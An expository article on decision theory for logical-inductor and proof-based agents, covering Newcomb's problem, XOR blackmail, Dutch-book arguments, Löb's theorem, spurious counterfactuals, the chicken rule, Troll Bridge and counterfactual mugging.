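The standard example is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise.

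Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, because the agent can no longer affect what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whether that box is full or empty. Evidential decision theory usually recommends one-boxing, because an agent that one-boxes can expect the opaque box to contain the million, while an agent that two-boxes can expect it to be empty.

To turn this into a problem for a logical-inductor agent, let the agent's own inductor make the prediction. If pₙ is the probability that the inductor gives on day n to the agent's one-boxing, the agent's utility is

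Uₙ = 10pₙ − 1 if it one-boxes, and Uₙ = 10pₙ if it two-boxes.

The predictor puts more in the opaque box the more it expects one-boxing, and one-boxing costs the agent 1, the value of the transparent box. In the long run, an agent that reliably one-boxes gets 10 − 1 = 9 a day, while one that reliably two-boxes gets 0.

### Two agents that learn to two-box

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began discussing two simple agents for such problems soon after they developed logical induction, and Abram Demski later worked out how each behaves. Both explore on the days when the self-referential sentence Sₙ is true. On other days, each takes the action with the highest estimated utility, but they estimate it differently:

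- LIEDT, the evidential agent, uses Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a), the expected utility given that it takes action a.
- LICDT, the causal agent, uses Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a and Sₙ), the expected utility given that it explores and takes a.

Demski proved that LIEDT learns to two-box on every day it doesn't explore, even though evidential decision theory one-boxes. The agent can look up pₙ before it acts, so its estimates approach 10pₙ − 1 for one-boxing and 10pₙ for two-boxing. Two-boxing therefore looks better by 1 whatever pₙ is. LICDT also learns to two-box, because the inductor can't predict which days are exploration days and pₙ doesn't depend on whether the agent is about to explore.

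Suppose the agent explores on 5% of days and takes each action on half of those days. The table gives the agent's utility for two habits, once the predictor has learned them.

| The agent's habit | pₙ | Utility when it one-boxes | Utility when it two-boxes | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes unless exploring | 0.975 | 8.75 | 9.75 | 8.775 |
| Two-boxes unless exploring | 0.025 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.225 |

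An agent that habitually one-boxes finds that it earns 1 more on the rare days when it explores by two-boxing. It therefore two-boxes more often, the predictor notices, and pₙ falls. Once two-boxing is its habit, the agent sees that it earns 1 less whenever it explores by one-boxing, so it has no reason to go back. Its estimates of the difference between the two actions at a given pₙ are correct throughout. But it loses more than 8 a day because its habit changes pₙ, and it can't learn this from a single day's exploration.

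The same problem arises when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. If both start by cooperating, an exploratory defection surprises the opponent and earns the agent a higher reward. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect it, and both end up worse off than when they cooperated.

### What the predictor has to know

The evidential argument for one-boxing relies on the choice being evidence about the prediction. For LIEDT it isn't, because the agent already knows the prediction. The agent also knows its own habits, which are the predictor's only information. Once the agent has taken these habits into account, learning that it has one-boxed gives it no further evidence about what is in the box.

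Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* reports that some philosophers make a similar claim about any agent that is still deliberating. They hold that such an agent should not treat its choice as evidence about the past, in which case even evidential decision theory recommends two-boxing. Whether LIEDT two-boxes depends on the predictor. If the predictor knows exactly what the agent will do, even on exploration days, one-boxing always gives 9 and two-boxing always gives 0, so both agents learn to one-box.

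A predictor between these extremes might foresee the actual choice with probability q and otherwise rely on pₙ. One-boxing then raises the expected contents of the opaque box by 10q and still gives up 1, so both agents one-box if q is above 10%.

LICDT can one-box, even though causal decision theory says that a choice can't affect an earlier prediction, because it has no physical theory of causes and learns by experiment what its actions affect. A prediction that matches its exploratory choices looks just like an effect of those choices. Demski's informal principle is that such an agent treats anything that knows more about its action than the agent does as a consequence of that action.

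Logical inductors share this problem with *value-based* learners, which estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it takes is at least as good as any alternative, given how the environment responds to an agent that follows the policy. They prove that any policy a value-based learner settles on must be ratifiable, provided that the learner explores infinitely often and its estimates become accurate. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent known for one-boxing would earn more on any given day by taking both boxes. The only ratifiable policy is two-boxing, which earns the least.

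An agent that explores less and less still gets this result, as long as it never stops exploring completely. If it does stop, it could keep one-boxing, but it could equally get stuck on any other action, good or bad.

In some problems, the only ratifiable policy is also the best. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value-based learners correctly learn to play each move a third of the time. Others never settle on a policy. For example, suppose Death will go to whichever of two cities he predicts a traveller will choose. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't randomise evenly, so it can't settle on this policy.

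An agent can avoid the problem in Newcomb's case by comparing whole policies. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, test an agent that does this when the opaque box may hold $10 and the transparent one holds $1. The predictor reads the agent's policy with accuracy α, where 0.5 is pure guessing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, its expected winnings change with p at a rate of

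10 × (2α − 1) − 1,

which is positive when α is above 0.55. The agent one-boxes above this accuracy and two-boxes below it, as it should. However, Aryal and colleagues give it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn. Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could estimate the value of policies instead of actions, but say it remains to be seen how practical this is.

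### Paying a blackmailer

LICDT fails at *XOR blackmail*, a problem that causal decision theory is supposed to handle well. Each day there is a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the agent 2. A researcher who can predict both the disaster and the agent sends a letter asking for a payment of 1 when exactly one of these is true: the disaster has happened, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. "XOR" is short for the logical operation "exclusive or".

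Paying does not prevent the disaster, so causal decision theory recommends refusing. But once the letter has arrived, an agent that pays can infer that there is no disaster and ends up with a utility of −1, while an agent that refuses can infer that there is one and ends up with −2.

Over many days, refusing is much better. Without exploration, an agent that always refuses receives the letter only on disaster days and averages

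0.01 × (−2) = −0.02.

An agent that always pays receives the letter on the 99% of days without a disaster and averages

0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−2) = −1.01.

Demski proved that LICDT learns to pay whenever it receives the letter and isn't exploring. It learns from days when the letter arrived and it explored. The researcher foresaw those choices too, so on those days there was no disaster if the agent paid and a disaster if it refused. The researcher therefore selected the cases the agent learns from, which prevents exploration from working like a randomised trial, as it should. Most of the cost of being an agent that pays comes from receiving so many letters, but the agent compares paying with refusing only after a letter has arrived.

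Demski later found that another exploration method makes the agent refuse most of the time, though for a bad reason. Under the probabilistic chicken rule, an agent that is more than 95% sure it will pay must refuse. In the long run, its forecasts after receiving a letter match what it does, so it must refuse at least 5% of letters. The researcher sends a letter that the agent will refuse only on disaster days. If disasters happen on 1% of days, letters can arrive on at most 20% of days, and the agent pays on at most 19% of days instead of 99%. If disasters happen on 0.1% of days, it pays on less than 2%.

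On most days, the researcher finds that the agent would refuse and sends nothing. This is a good result, but the agent would refuse because it is too confident that it would pay, whether or not paying is a good idea. The same rule does harm when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor then fills the second box only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. If the agent often saw the box full, it would become almost certain that it one-boxes in that situation, and the rule would make it two-box. The predictor foresees this, so after a finite number of full boxes the agent sees only empty ones.

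### When the two agents should agree

LIEDT and LICDT usually end up with similar estimates. If LIEDT settles on one action, it takes the others only when exploring, so its estimates for those actions are the same as LICDT's. Their estimates for the usual action can differ only if that action has a different result when the agent chooses it than when the agent takes it to explore.

Demski's definition of a *fair* decision problem rules out this difference by requiring each action to have the same long-run expected utility whether the agent explores or chooses. It also requires that two agents who take each action with the same long-run probability get the same expected utility from each action. A meaningful comparison needs some such restriction, because otherwise an environment could penalize one method of choosing. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision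 Theorists*, note that any decision theory does worse than some other theory in a problem that rewards agents for using the other one.

The only proof of agreement is the theorem on exploration, which covers the simplest case, where actions have fixed and distinct utilities. That case includes Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but not the version with pₙ.

In a wider class of fair problems, utilities may also vary continuously with the agent's action probabilities. Such a problem always has at least one equilibrium, a set of action probabilities that is a best response to itself. If either agent's probabilities converge, they converge to an equilibrium, but the two agents might converge to different equilibria or not converge at all.

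Demski conjectures that the two agents can reach the same equilibria, possibly with different logical inductors, if the utilities also depend only on the action taken and the probabilities that the agent's own inductor gives to its actions. The version of Newcomb's problem with pₙ belongs to this class, and both agents two-box in it, but nobody has proved the general claim.

### Is two-boxing a mistake?

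A defender of causal decision theory can say that LIEDT makes no mistake in Newcomb's problem. The contents of the opaque box are fixed before LIEDT chooses, and each day it earns 1 more by taking both boxes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that almost all one-boxers leave with $1 million while most two-boxers leave with $1,000, but he still considers two-boxing the rational choice. On this view, two-boxers end up poorer because the predictor left them less money, and taking both boxes was still their best option.

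Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, adds that average winnings in one kind of problem prove little about which theory is better, since for almost any two theories there are cases where each does better than the other. He gives a series of choices in which people who follow evidential decision theory predictably earn less than those who follow causal decision theory.

The case for one-boxing is that the predictor left little money because of how the agent chooses. A designer who could pick either habit in the table would pick one-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that before the predictor examines the agent, causal decision theory also recommends committing to one-boxing, and even paying for the chance, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. Evidential decision theory is similarly inconsistent over time. When both boxes are transparent,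 it recommends committing to one-boxing before the agent looks inside, but two-boxing afterwards.

Each theory's advice thus changes once the agent can no longer influence the prediction or is no longer uncertain about it. For a designer whose agent will face predictors many times, the earlier point of view seems right, and LIEDT and LICDT both fail by that standard. Agents that choose policies early, or that test decision rules by their results as BRIAs do, can learn to one-box in some versions of the problem.

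### Making a causal agent lose money

Oesterheld and Conitzer construct a case where a causal agent pays to play a losing game, which is more damaging than winning less than someone else. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

The seller can't have predicted that the buyer would take both boxes, so at least one contains $3. A causal buyer must therefore think that at least one box has a 50% or greater chance of being full. That box appears to be worth at least $1.50, so the buyer pays $1 for it. But whichever box the buyer takes is full only 25% of the time, so the buyer loses an average of 25 cents. A seller who predicted correctly only 51% of the time could still profit by putting in $2.02 instead of $3.

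In a second version, the buyer can pay 20 cents on Monday not to get the offer on Tuesday. A causal buyer knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so it pays the 20 cents. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

One defence is to choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. She can respond by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer use a coin. Another defence is to give up precise probabilities. A buyer who considers several probability distributions and judges each option by whichever is worst for it would decline both boxes, but would still two-box in Newcomb's problem. The argument is therefore strongest against causal agents with precise beliefs and predictable choices, which include most computer programs.

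LICDT might escape for a different reason. If the seller predicted LICDT's exploratory purchases as accurately as its deliberate ones, LICDT would find money in only a quarter of the boxes it bought while exploring, and would learn to buy neither box.

### A bet against the difference between two estimates

In 2020 Demski gave a more general argument that an agent's causal estimate of an action's value should equal the value it expects conditional on taking that action. "Causal" here covers any estimate of what an action would lead to, even one not based on a theory of physical causes.

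Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and the same payoffs as before, and just before choosing, it thinks there is a 10% chance that it will one-box. Its causal estimates are 10 × 0.1 − 1 = 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, while its conditional expectations are 9 and 0. A bookmaker can then proceed in two steps.

1. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers, for 0.20, a contract that pays the agent's utility from the boxes if it one-boxes and nothing if it two-boxes. The agent values this at 0.1 × 9 = 0.90, so it buys.
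2. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 0.10. If the agent is considering one-boxing, its causal estimate of the payment is 0. If it is considering two-boxing, the contract pays nothing. Either way, it prefers to sell.

The agent loses 0.10 whatever it chooses. The bookmaker needs to know only the agent's own estimates and probabilities. The agent cannot defend the sale by saying that it has learned what it will do, because it would have sold in either case and could have foreseen this when it bought the contract. The argument assumes that the bets do not change the agent's choice, which is plausible if the stakes are small enough.

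A more serious objection is that the 10% may come entirely from forced exploration. An agent that otherwise always intends to two-box sells the contract back as part of that plan. On the 10% of days when it explores, it one-boxes without having sold, and gains 9 − 0.20 = 8.80. It loses 0.10 on other days, so its average profit is 0.79, at the bookmaker's expense. Demski replied that the argument is about the advice a theory gives, and that an exploring agent would lose money if it followed the causal advice to sell in every case. This defends the argument as a criticism of causal decision theory, but the bookmaker still has no sure profit from such an agent.

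The argument also weakens as the action becomes rarer. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version, notes that the possible loss is proportional to the action's probability. If the agent one-boxes rarely enough, the bookmaker's total gains are limited, as a trader's are. A standard that forbids only unlimited losses would then allow the two estimates to differ forever.

If the agent is certain that it won't one-box, the argument doesn't constrain its estimate for one-boxing. The conditional expectation requires dividing by zero, and the agent won't pay anything for a contract that it knows will be void. The bookmaker could instead pay the agent to accept a contract and later charge it to cancel, but an agent that two-boxes would keep the payment and let the contract lapse. A causal agent that knows it will two-box is therefore safe from the bookmaker, because its two estimates for two-boxing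 agree and no bet can test its estimate for one-boxing.

The argument also doesn't count against LIEDT or LICDT when the predictor knows no more than they do. The causal and conditional estimates are then both 10pₙ − 1 for one-boxing and 10pₙ for two-boxing, so there is no difference to exploit, though an agent that passes this test can still earn almost nothing.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* asks whether a market could at least teach an agent that a perfect predictor's forecast will match its choice. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take either action. With the payoffs used here, traders who think the box's contents are independent of the choice value one-boxing at 4 and two-boxing at 5. Traders who think the contents will match the choice value one-boxing at 9 and two-boxing at 0. The second group is right about whichever action the agent takes, so it should make money.

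With called-off bets, it does. But suppose the market instead trades permanent shares in what each action would have led to. If the agent one-boxes and gets 9, the first group concludes that the box was full and that two-boxing would have given 10. If that group has most of the money, it pushes the price of the two-boxing share to 10. Traders who bet on 0 may never recover their losses, because nobody sees what two-boxing would have given. The post therefore favours something like called-off bets. It also calls for causal estimates that come to match conditional expectations without being calculated from them, because a proof about the agent's own choice can distort a conditional expectation. It gives no finished method for producing them, and it leaves XOR blackmail to theories in which the agent chooses a whole policy.

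## Proofs that make a good action look bad

An agent that knows its own program can prove theorems about what it will do. Finding more proofs can make its decisions worse, even if every proof is sound. An if-then statement about an action can be true simply because the agent never takes that action, and an agent that compares its options using such statements may reject the better one. This can happen even without a wealthy trader in the agent's market or a predictor in its environment.

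### Löb's theorem

The mistake depends on a theorem that the German mathematician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic ("arithmetic" from here on) and to other systems that can express statements about their own proofs. Write □P for "arithmetic proves P", and P → Q for "if P, then Q". The theorem is:

If arithmetic proves □P → P, then arithmetic proves P.

In words, if arithmetic can show that P would be true if it were provable, then it can prove P outright.

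By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove □P → P ("if arithmetic proves P, then P is true") only for statements P that it already proves. Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P is equivalent to "arithmetic does not prove 0 = 1", which means that arithmetic is consistent. So if arithmetic could prove its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An agent that reasons in arithmetic therefore cannot prove that its own reasoning is consistent.

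An article in the magazine Inference compares Löb's theorem to Curry's paradox, which concerns sentences like "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". The proof of Löb's theorem uses a similar sentence K, which is equivalent to □K → P.

1. Suppose arithmetic proves K. Then it proves □K → P. It can also check its proof of K, so it proves □K. It therefore proves P.
2. Arithmetic can follow step 1, so it proves □K → □P. If it also proves □P → P, then it proves □K → P.
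3. But □K → P is equivalent to K, so arithmetic proves K and, by step 1, P.

### An agent that proves it should take $5

Suppose an agent must again choose between $5 and $10. Let A be its choice and U the number of dollars it gets. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. Now let Q be the statement

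(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

If arithmetic proves Q, the agent finds the proof and takes $5. The first half of Q is then true because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So Q is true if it is provable. This reasoning about the agent's program can be formalized in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves □Q → Q. By Löb's theorem, it also proves Q, and the agent therefore takes $5.

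Everything the agent has proved is true, but it mistakenly treats "A = 10 → U = 0" as information about what it would get by taking $10. The statement is a spurious counterfactual, true only because the agent doesn't take $10. Garrabrant's agent made the same choice because no trader could profit by correcting its estimate, whereas this agent relies on a valid proof.

*Pitfalls with Proofs*, a 2022 introduction to these problems, describes a robot called Rob who is easy to manipulate because, when he sees a proof that he will take an action, he takes it. A proof that Rob will take $5 would make him take it, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The same is true of every other action, so someone who chooses which proofs Rob sees can choose what he does.

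### The chicken rule

The usual remedy is the chicken rule. Before comparing its options, the agent checks for a proof in arithmetic that it won't take some action. If there is one, the agent takes that action at once.

Suppose arithmetic still proved Q. It also proves that taking $10 pays $10, since this is how the payoffs are defined. Together these imply that the agent does not take $10. But the chicken rule would then make the agent take it, so arithmetic would have proved something false. If arithmetic proves only truths, it therefore doesn't prove Q. The agent finds no proof that $5 is better, so it takes $10. It never has to act on the chicken rule, because having the rule ensures that there is no proof that it won't take $10.

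Some agents get this protection without an added rule. Soares and Fallenstein describe one in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. It has an oracle that can tell it whether any given statement is provable in arithmetic. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it checks whether any action provably leads to it, and it takes the first such action it finds.

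If arithmetic proved that this agent won't take some action a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome, because a false condition implies anything. The agent would then take a, unless it first found another action that provably leads to the best outcome. But if it took a, arithmetic would have proved something false. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or there is no action that arithmetic proves it won't take, and all the proofs it finds are genuine. Soares and Fallenstein credit this argument to Benson-Tilsen. *Musings on Exploration* describes the effect as an implicit form of exploration.

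Even with the oracle, the agent that proved Q would take $5, because it looks for proofs that $10 is worse. Soares and Fallenstein's agent looks for the best outcome first, so a spurious proof makes an untaken action look attractive.

The protection is also limited to the agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same procedure to a program that always chooses Low from Low, Medium and High, which yield 1, 2 and 3. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't choose Medium, and so proves that Medium would yield 3. If the procedure considers Medium before High, it reports Medium as the program's best option.

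### The troll under the bridge

The chicken rule would make an agent act absurdly if its logic were inconsistent, and the agent can't prove that it isn't. Sam Eisenstat built a decision problem around this gap. Demski's write-up, *Troll Bridge*, tells it as a story in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. In the first version, the agent's utility is:

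- +10 if it crosses and arithmetic is consistent
- −10 if it crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent
- 0 if it stays on its own side.

An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that crossing is a good idea, so a proof from such a system would be a bad reason to cross.

Staying certainly gives 0, so a simple proof-based agent can cross if arithmetic proves that crossing gives +10, and otherwise stay. Let L be the statement "if the agent crosses, then U = −10".

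1. Suppose that arithmetic proves L and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if arithmetic also proves that crossing gives +10. Crossing can't give both −10 and +10, so arithmetic proves that the agent stays.
3. Arithmetic can also check the proof that crossing gives +10, and work out that the agent crosses when such a proof exists. It therefore proves that the agent crosses as well as that it stays, so it is inconsistent.
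4. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
5. So if arithmetic proves L, then L is true. Arithmetic can follow steps 1 to 4, so by Löb's theorem it proves L.

The agent now has a proof that crossing gives −10. If arithmetic is consistent, it has no proof that crossing gives +10, so it stays. (Demski's write-up applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general, and the order used here avoids the problem.)

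The agent's refusal to cross is understandable. It takes only actions that it can prove to be good, and the bridge is safe only if arithmetic is consistent, which the agent can't prove. But it is strange that the agent is certain the bridge would have blown up, since one would expect it to be unsure.

Eisenstat's original version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll and is aimed at a conjecture of Garrabrant's. The conjecture was that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not-ψ", then ψ is what would happen if φ were true. In Eisenstat's example, the agent searches for proofs of length at most n. There is a proof in arithmetic that the risky action gives the bad outcome, and its length grows only like the logarithm of n. There is also a proof that the action gives the good outcome, but it is vacuous,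 because it works by running the agent and seeing that it does something else. This second proof must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken the action. The proof of the bad outcome is therefore much shorter, so the conjecture wrongly implies that the risky action would turn out badly.

The commenter who questioned that use of Löb's theorem had first objected that the Troll Bridge proof would fail if the agent were programmed to cross whenever its search found nothing. Demski replied that the troll could then count crossing by default as another bad reason. He thought the proof would still work, though he hadn't checked it in detail.

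### Refusing to risk a millionth

An agent that weighs probabilities should do better, because it can cross as a calculated risk. Demski considers one that gives probability zero to anything arithmetic refutes, and uses these rules in order:

- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(stay) = 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if they are equal.

The first two rules are a chicken rule for probabilities. They also ensure that the agent never divides by zero when computing a conditional expectation. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

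Suppose again that arithmetic proves L and that the agent crosses. The agent's probabilities are consistent with the proof, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. Since crossing looked worse, the agent must have crossed because of the first rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. L is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves L, so the agent stays.

The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose the explosion costs only 0.000001, and let q be the probability that the agent would be crossing for the bad reason. An ordinary calculation values crossing at

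10 × (1 − q) − 0.000001 × q,

which is positive unless q is above about 99.99999%. The agent refuses anyway, because the proof has made it certain of the explosion, however unlikely it would otherwise have thought the bad reason.

### An agent that has already crossed safely

Letting the agent learn from occasional exploratory crossings does not fix this in Demski's version for an exploring agent, because the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore. Demski treats exploration as a relative of the chicken rule, since both make the agent take an action it would otherwise avoid, for reasons unrelated to whether the action is good. If arithmetic proves L, the agent crosses only when it is exploring or following the chicken rule. The bridge blows up in both cases, so Löb's theorem applies as before.

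Demski says that an exploring logical-inductor agent eventually reaches the same conclusion. It may cross by choice for a long time, earning +10 each time and apparently learning that crossing is safe, before it finds the proof and stops. His write-up leaves out the argument for this case. His earlier *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) sketches an argument that a related agent fails too. That agent uses prices from an earlier day to choose a policy for using later prices, and the argument applies as long as the earlier day keeps moving forward. Demski hadn't checked the sketch in detail.

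A full proof would have to show how quickly a proof of L changes the agent's estimates. The criterion guarantees accurate prices only in the limit, but the argument works only if a proof found by day n makes crossing look worse than staying on that same day. The sketch assumes this holds for large enough n, and that the agent can tell when n is large enough.

The proof would also need a suitable form of Löb's theorem, because "provable" now means "proved by day n". One commenter argued that the theorem can't apply to a search that finds only finitely many proofs. Demski answered that a limited prover can still prove a version of the theorem about itself under extra assumptions, which are needed because nothing guarantees that it will find the right proof. He pointed to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), which proves a version for reasoners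 with limited memory and speed.

*Passing Troll Bridge*, a 2018 post, studies how a logical inductor reacts to such a proof. The post assigns utilities of 1 to crossing safely, 0.5 to staying and 0 to an explosion. A wealthy trader tries to keep the agent crossing by buying contracts on crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents.

In the standard algorithm, this trader probably fails, because the algorithm limits how much a trader can lose but not how many shares it trades. Once a proof appears that crossing gives 0, selling contracts on crossing is risk-free. In every remaining world, the agent either stays, which cancels the contracts, or crosses and gets 0, and the seller keeps the whole price. A trader with $1 could therefore sell a million contracts at 51 cents, and the wealthy trader would have to risk $510,000 to hold the price. So a proof of L makes the agent stop crossing,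 as Löb's argument requires.

The post then changes the algorithm so that a trader's wealth also limits how many shares it can trade in a day. A proof of L could no longer overwhelm the wealthy trader, so the agent would keep crossing even if it saw one. L would no longer follow from its own provability, so Löb's theorem would give no proof of it. The post concludes that the agent can keep crossing except when it explores and chooses to stay. The conclusion relies on the unproved assumptions that reports of explosions don't arrive sooner than reports of safe crossings, and that a trader that keeps making losing bets against a much richer one is very unlikely to overtake it.

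The altered market is not strictly a logical inductor, because a trader who makes rapidly growing bets on settled sentences can exploit it. However, the post reports that all the good properties proved in "Logical Induction" still hold. If so, an agent can fail at Troll Bridge because its beliefs meet the full logical induction criterion, and succeed with slightly exploitable beliefs.

*Passing Troll Bridge* also disputes Garrabrant's example of the wealthy trader who keeps an agent taking $5. If a proof of what taking $10 pays appears before the agent chooses, a small trader can buy an enormous number of contracts on $10 without risk and push up their price. The example therefore works only if nobody can prove the payoff in advance. The post tentatively suggests that the order in which proofs appear could lead any logical inductor to settle on either option.

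### Is the agent reasoning badly?

Demski's main criticism is that the agent's reasoning is circular. He compares the agent to a chess player who sees that putting the queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the moves that follow, and that the plan would therefore fail.

A commenter replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day might be right to think this way. Demski agreed that a move that already looks foolish can be evidence of foolish moves to come, but argued that the reasoning makes no sense if the move looks foolish only because of the mistakes expected to follow it. He thought one could defend the proof-based agent because it never takes a risk it can't prove safe, which gives it an independent reason not to cross. This defense doesn't apply to the probabilistic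 agent, which can take risks and had no prior reason to think that crossing was foolish.

Eisenstat found the fault in the inference that if the agent crosses, there must be a proof that it should. The proof search causes the action, so this inference goes from effect to cause. It is logically valid, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent crossed. A causal reasoner would change the action and leave its causes as they are.

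Demski makes a similar point with the smoking lesion, a standard problem for evidential decision theory. A lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistent logic corresponds to the lesion.

Another commenter suggested that the agent's conclusion is right for an observer who knows the proof-based agent's program. An observer who sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but the agent should not use this inference while deciding. Demski agreed, but the suggestion leaves open how the agent should estimate the result of crossing.

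*Musings on Exploration* objects that the problem is unfair because the troll punishes experiments, and that no agent should have to do well in such an environment. Randomised trials are one of the best ways to learn what causes what, and a troll could be designed to target almost any method of exploring. For example, it could blow up the bridge whenever the expected value of the information passed some threshold, or whenever a human traveller felt like trying something unusual.

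This is a good objection to a version for simple learners that don't use logic. If such a learner starts out believing that crossing is bad, it crosses only to explore, and the troll punishes it every time, which confirms the belief. But a learner that starts out optimistic crosses by choice and is rewarded every time. Demski therefore doesn't count this version as a real Troll Bridge, in which an agent refuses to cross whatever it believed at first. He excludes a version in which the troll also punishes anyone without a record of successful crossings, because then nobody could ever cross successfully.

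The objection is weaker against the probabilistic agent, which never explores. If its logic is consistent, it never uses the rule that the troll punishes, so it could cross safely if it judged crossing to be better. The exploring agent with a long record of safe crossings also stops because of a proof, not because its experiments failed. Demski still accepts that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and he doesn't claim that such situations are common.

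Dropping the chicken rule would remove the troll's original target, but it would again allow the spurious proofs that made the agent take $5. Demski considers these proofs much more common.

### Letting estimates differ from proofs

One commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof, or return to its earlier beliefs afterwards. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent might have to stop before its other beliefs had become reasonable. An agent that returns to its earlier beliefs also has to remember to take a different path, and may work out from this what it was meant to forget.

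The agent could instead believe proofs less firmly, as the altered market does in *Passing Troll Bridge*. Demski calls this unprincipled in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). The agent is harder to exploit when it responds more fully to proofs, and the theory of belief gives no reason for it to respond less fully in this one case.

He prefers an agent that fully accepts proofs but doesn't use them to calculate what each action would cause. Suppose it separately estimates +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Even if it proved L, its estimate for crossing could remain +10, and it would cross because crossing looked better. The troll doesn't punish crossing for that reason, so the bridge would hold. A proof of L would therefore not make L true, and Löb's argument fails. With no proof of L to lower them, the agent's conditional expectations can match these estimates, leaving a bookmaker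 no difference to exploit.

Eisenstat had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal estimates in this broad sense. For some time he favoured allowing almost any such estimates, as long as they agreed with what happened when the agent took the action. He later accepted Demski's bookmaker argument that they should also match conditional expectations.

A commenter worried that such an agent would ignore conclusive evidence, since it could prove that crossing gives −10 and still expect +10. Demski accepted that any solution must allow this, because estimates that respect every such proof make the agent refuse to cross. He would test estimates against what happens when the agent crosses, and he expected that such an agent would never find the proof. If the troll punished any difference between the two kinds of estimate, it would punish every agent that doesn't reason evidentially. Evidential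 reasoners refuse to cross, so again no agent could succeed.

*Pitfalls with Proofs* adopts Demski's answer that Rob should keep the estimate for crossing he had before he considered the proof, because a contradiction within an imagined case does no harm. Rob then crosses if he starts out optimistic, but an agent also needs a way to correct bad estimates.

Demski suggests a new kind of called-off bet. In an ordinary logical inductor, a proof of L makes shares in "the agent crosses and gets +10" worthless, which lowers the conditional expectation. He would instead have traders buy and sell the whole bet as a single contract. A trader who lowered its price because of a proof would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, but it could also cross because the contract's price was high, which is a good reason. Demski thought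 someone had once worked out such contracts for logical induction, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat could not quickly reconstruct them.

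## Choosing a policy before knowing too much

An agent sometimes makes a bad decision because of something it knows. Garrabrant gave this as the second major obstacle for agents based on logical inductors, after the lack of feedback about untaken actions. For example, a predictor may reward an agent in one situation for what it would have done in another. Once the agent knows it is in the second situation, it has no reason to do what the predictor rewards in the first.

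### A bargain that knowledge spoils

The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. A reliable predictor explains the rules to the agent and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, the agent would like to commit to paying, because this is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 on average. After heads, paying loses $10, and both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing.

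*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in the same year, recommends paying. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, then takes the action that policy prescribes for its situation. It uses the coin's result only to look up that action.

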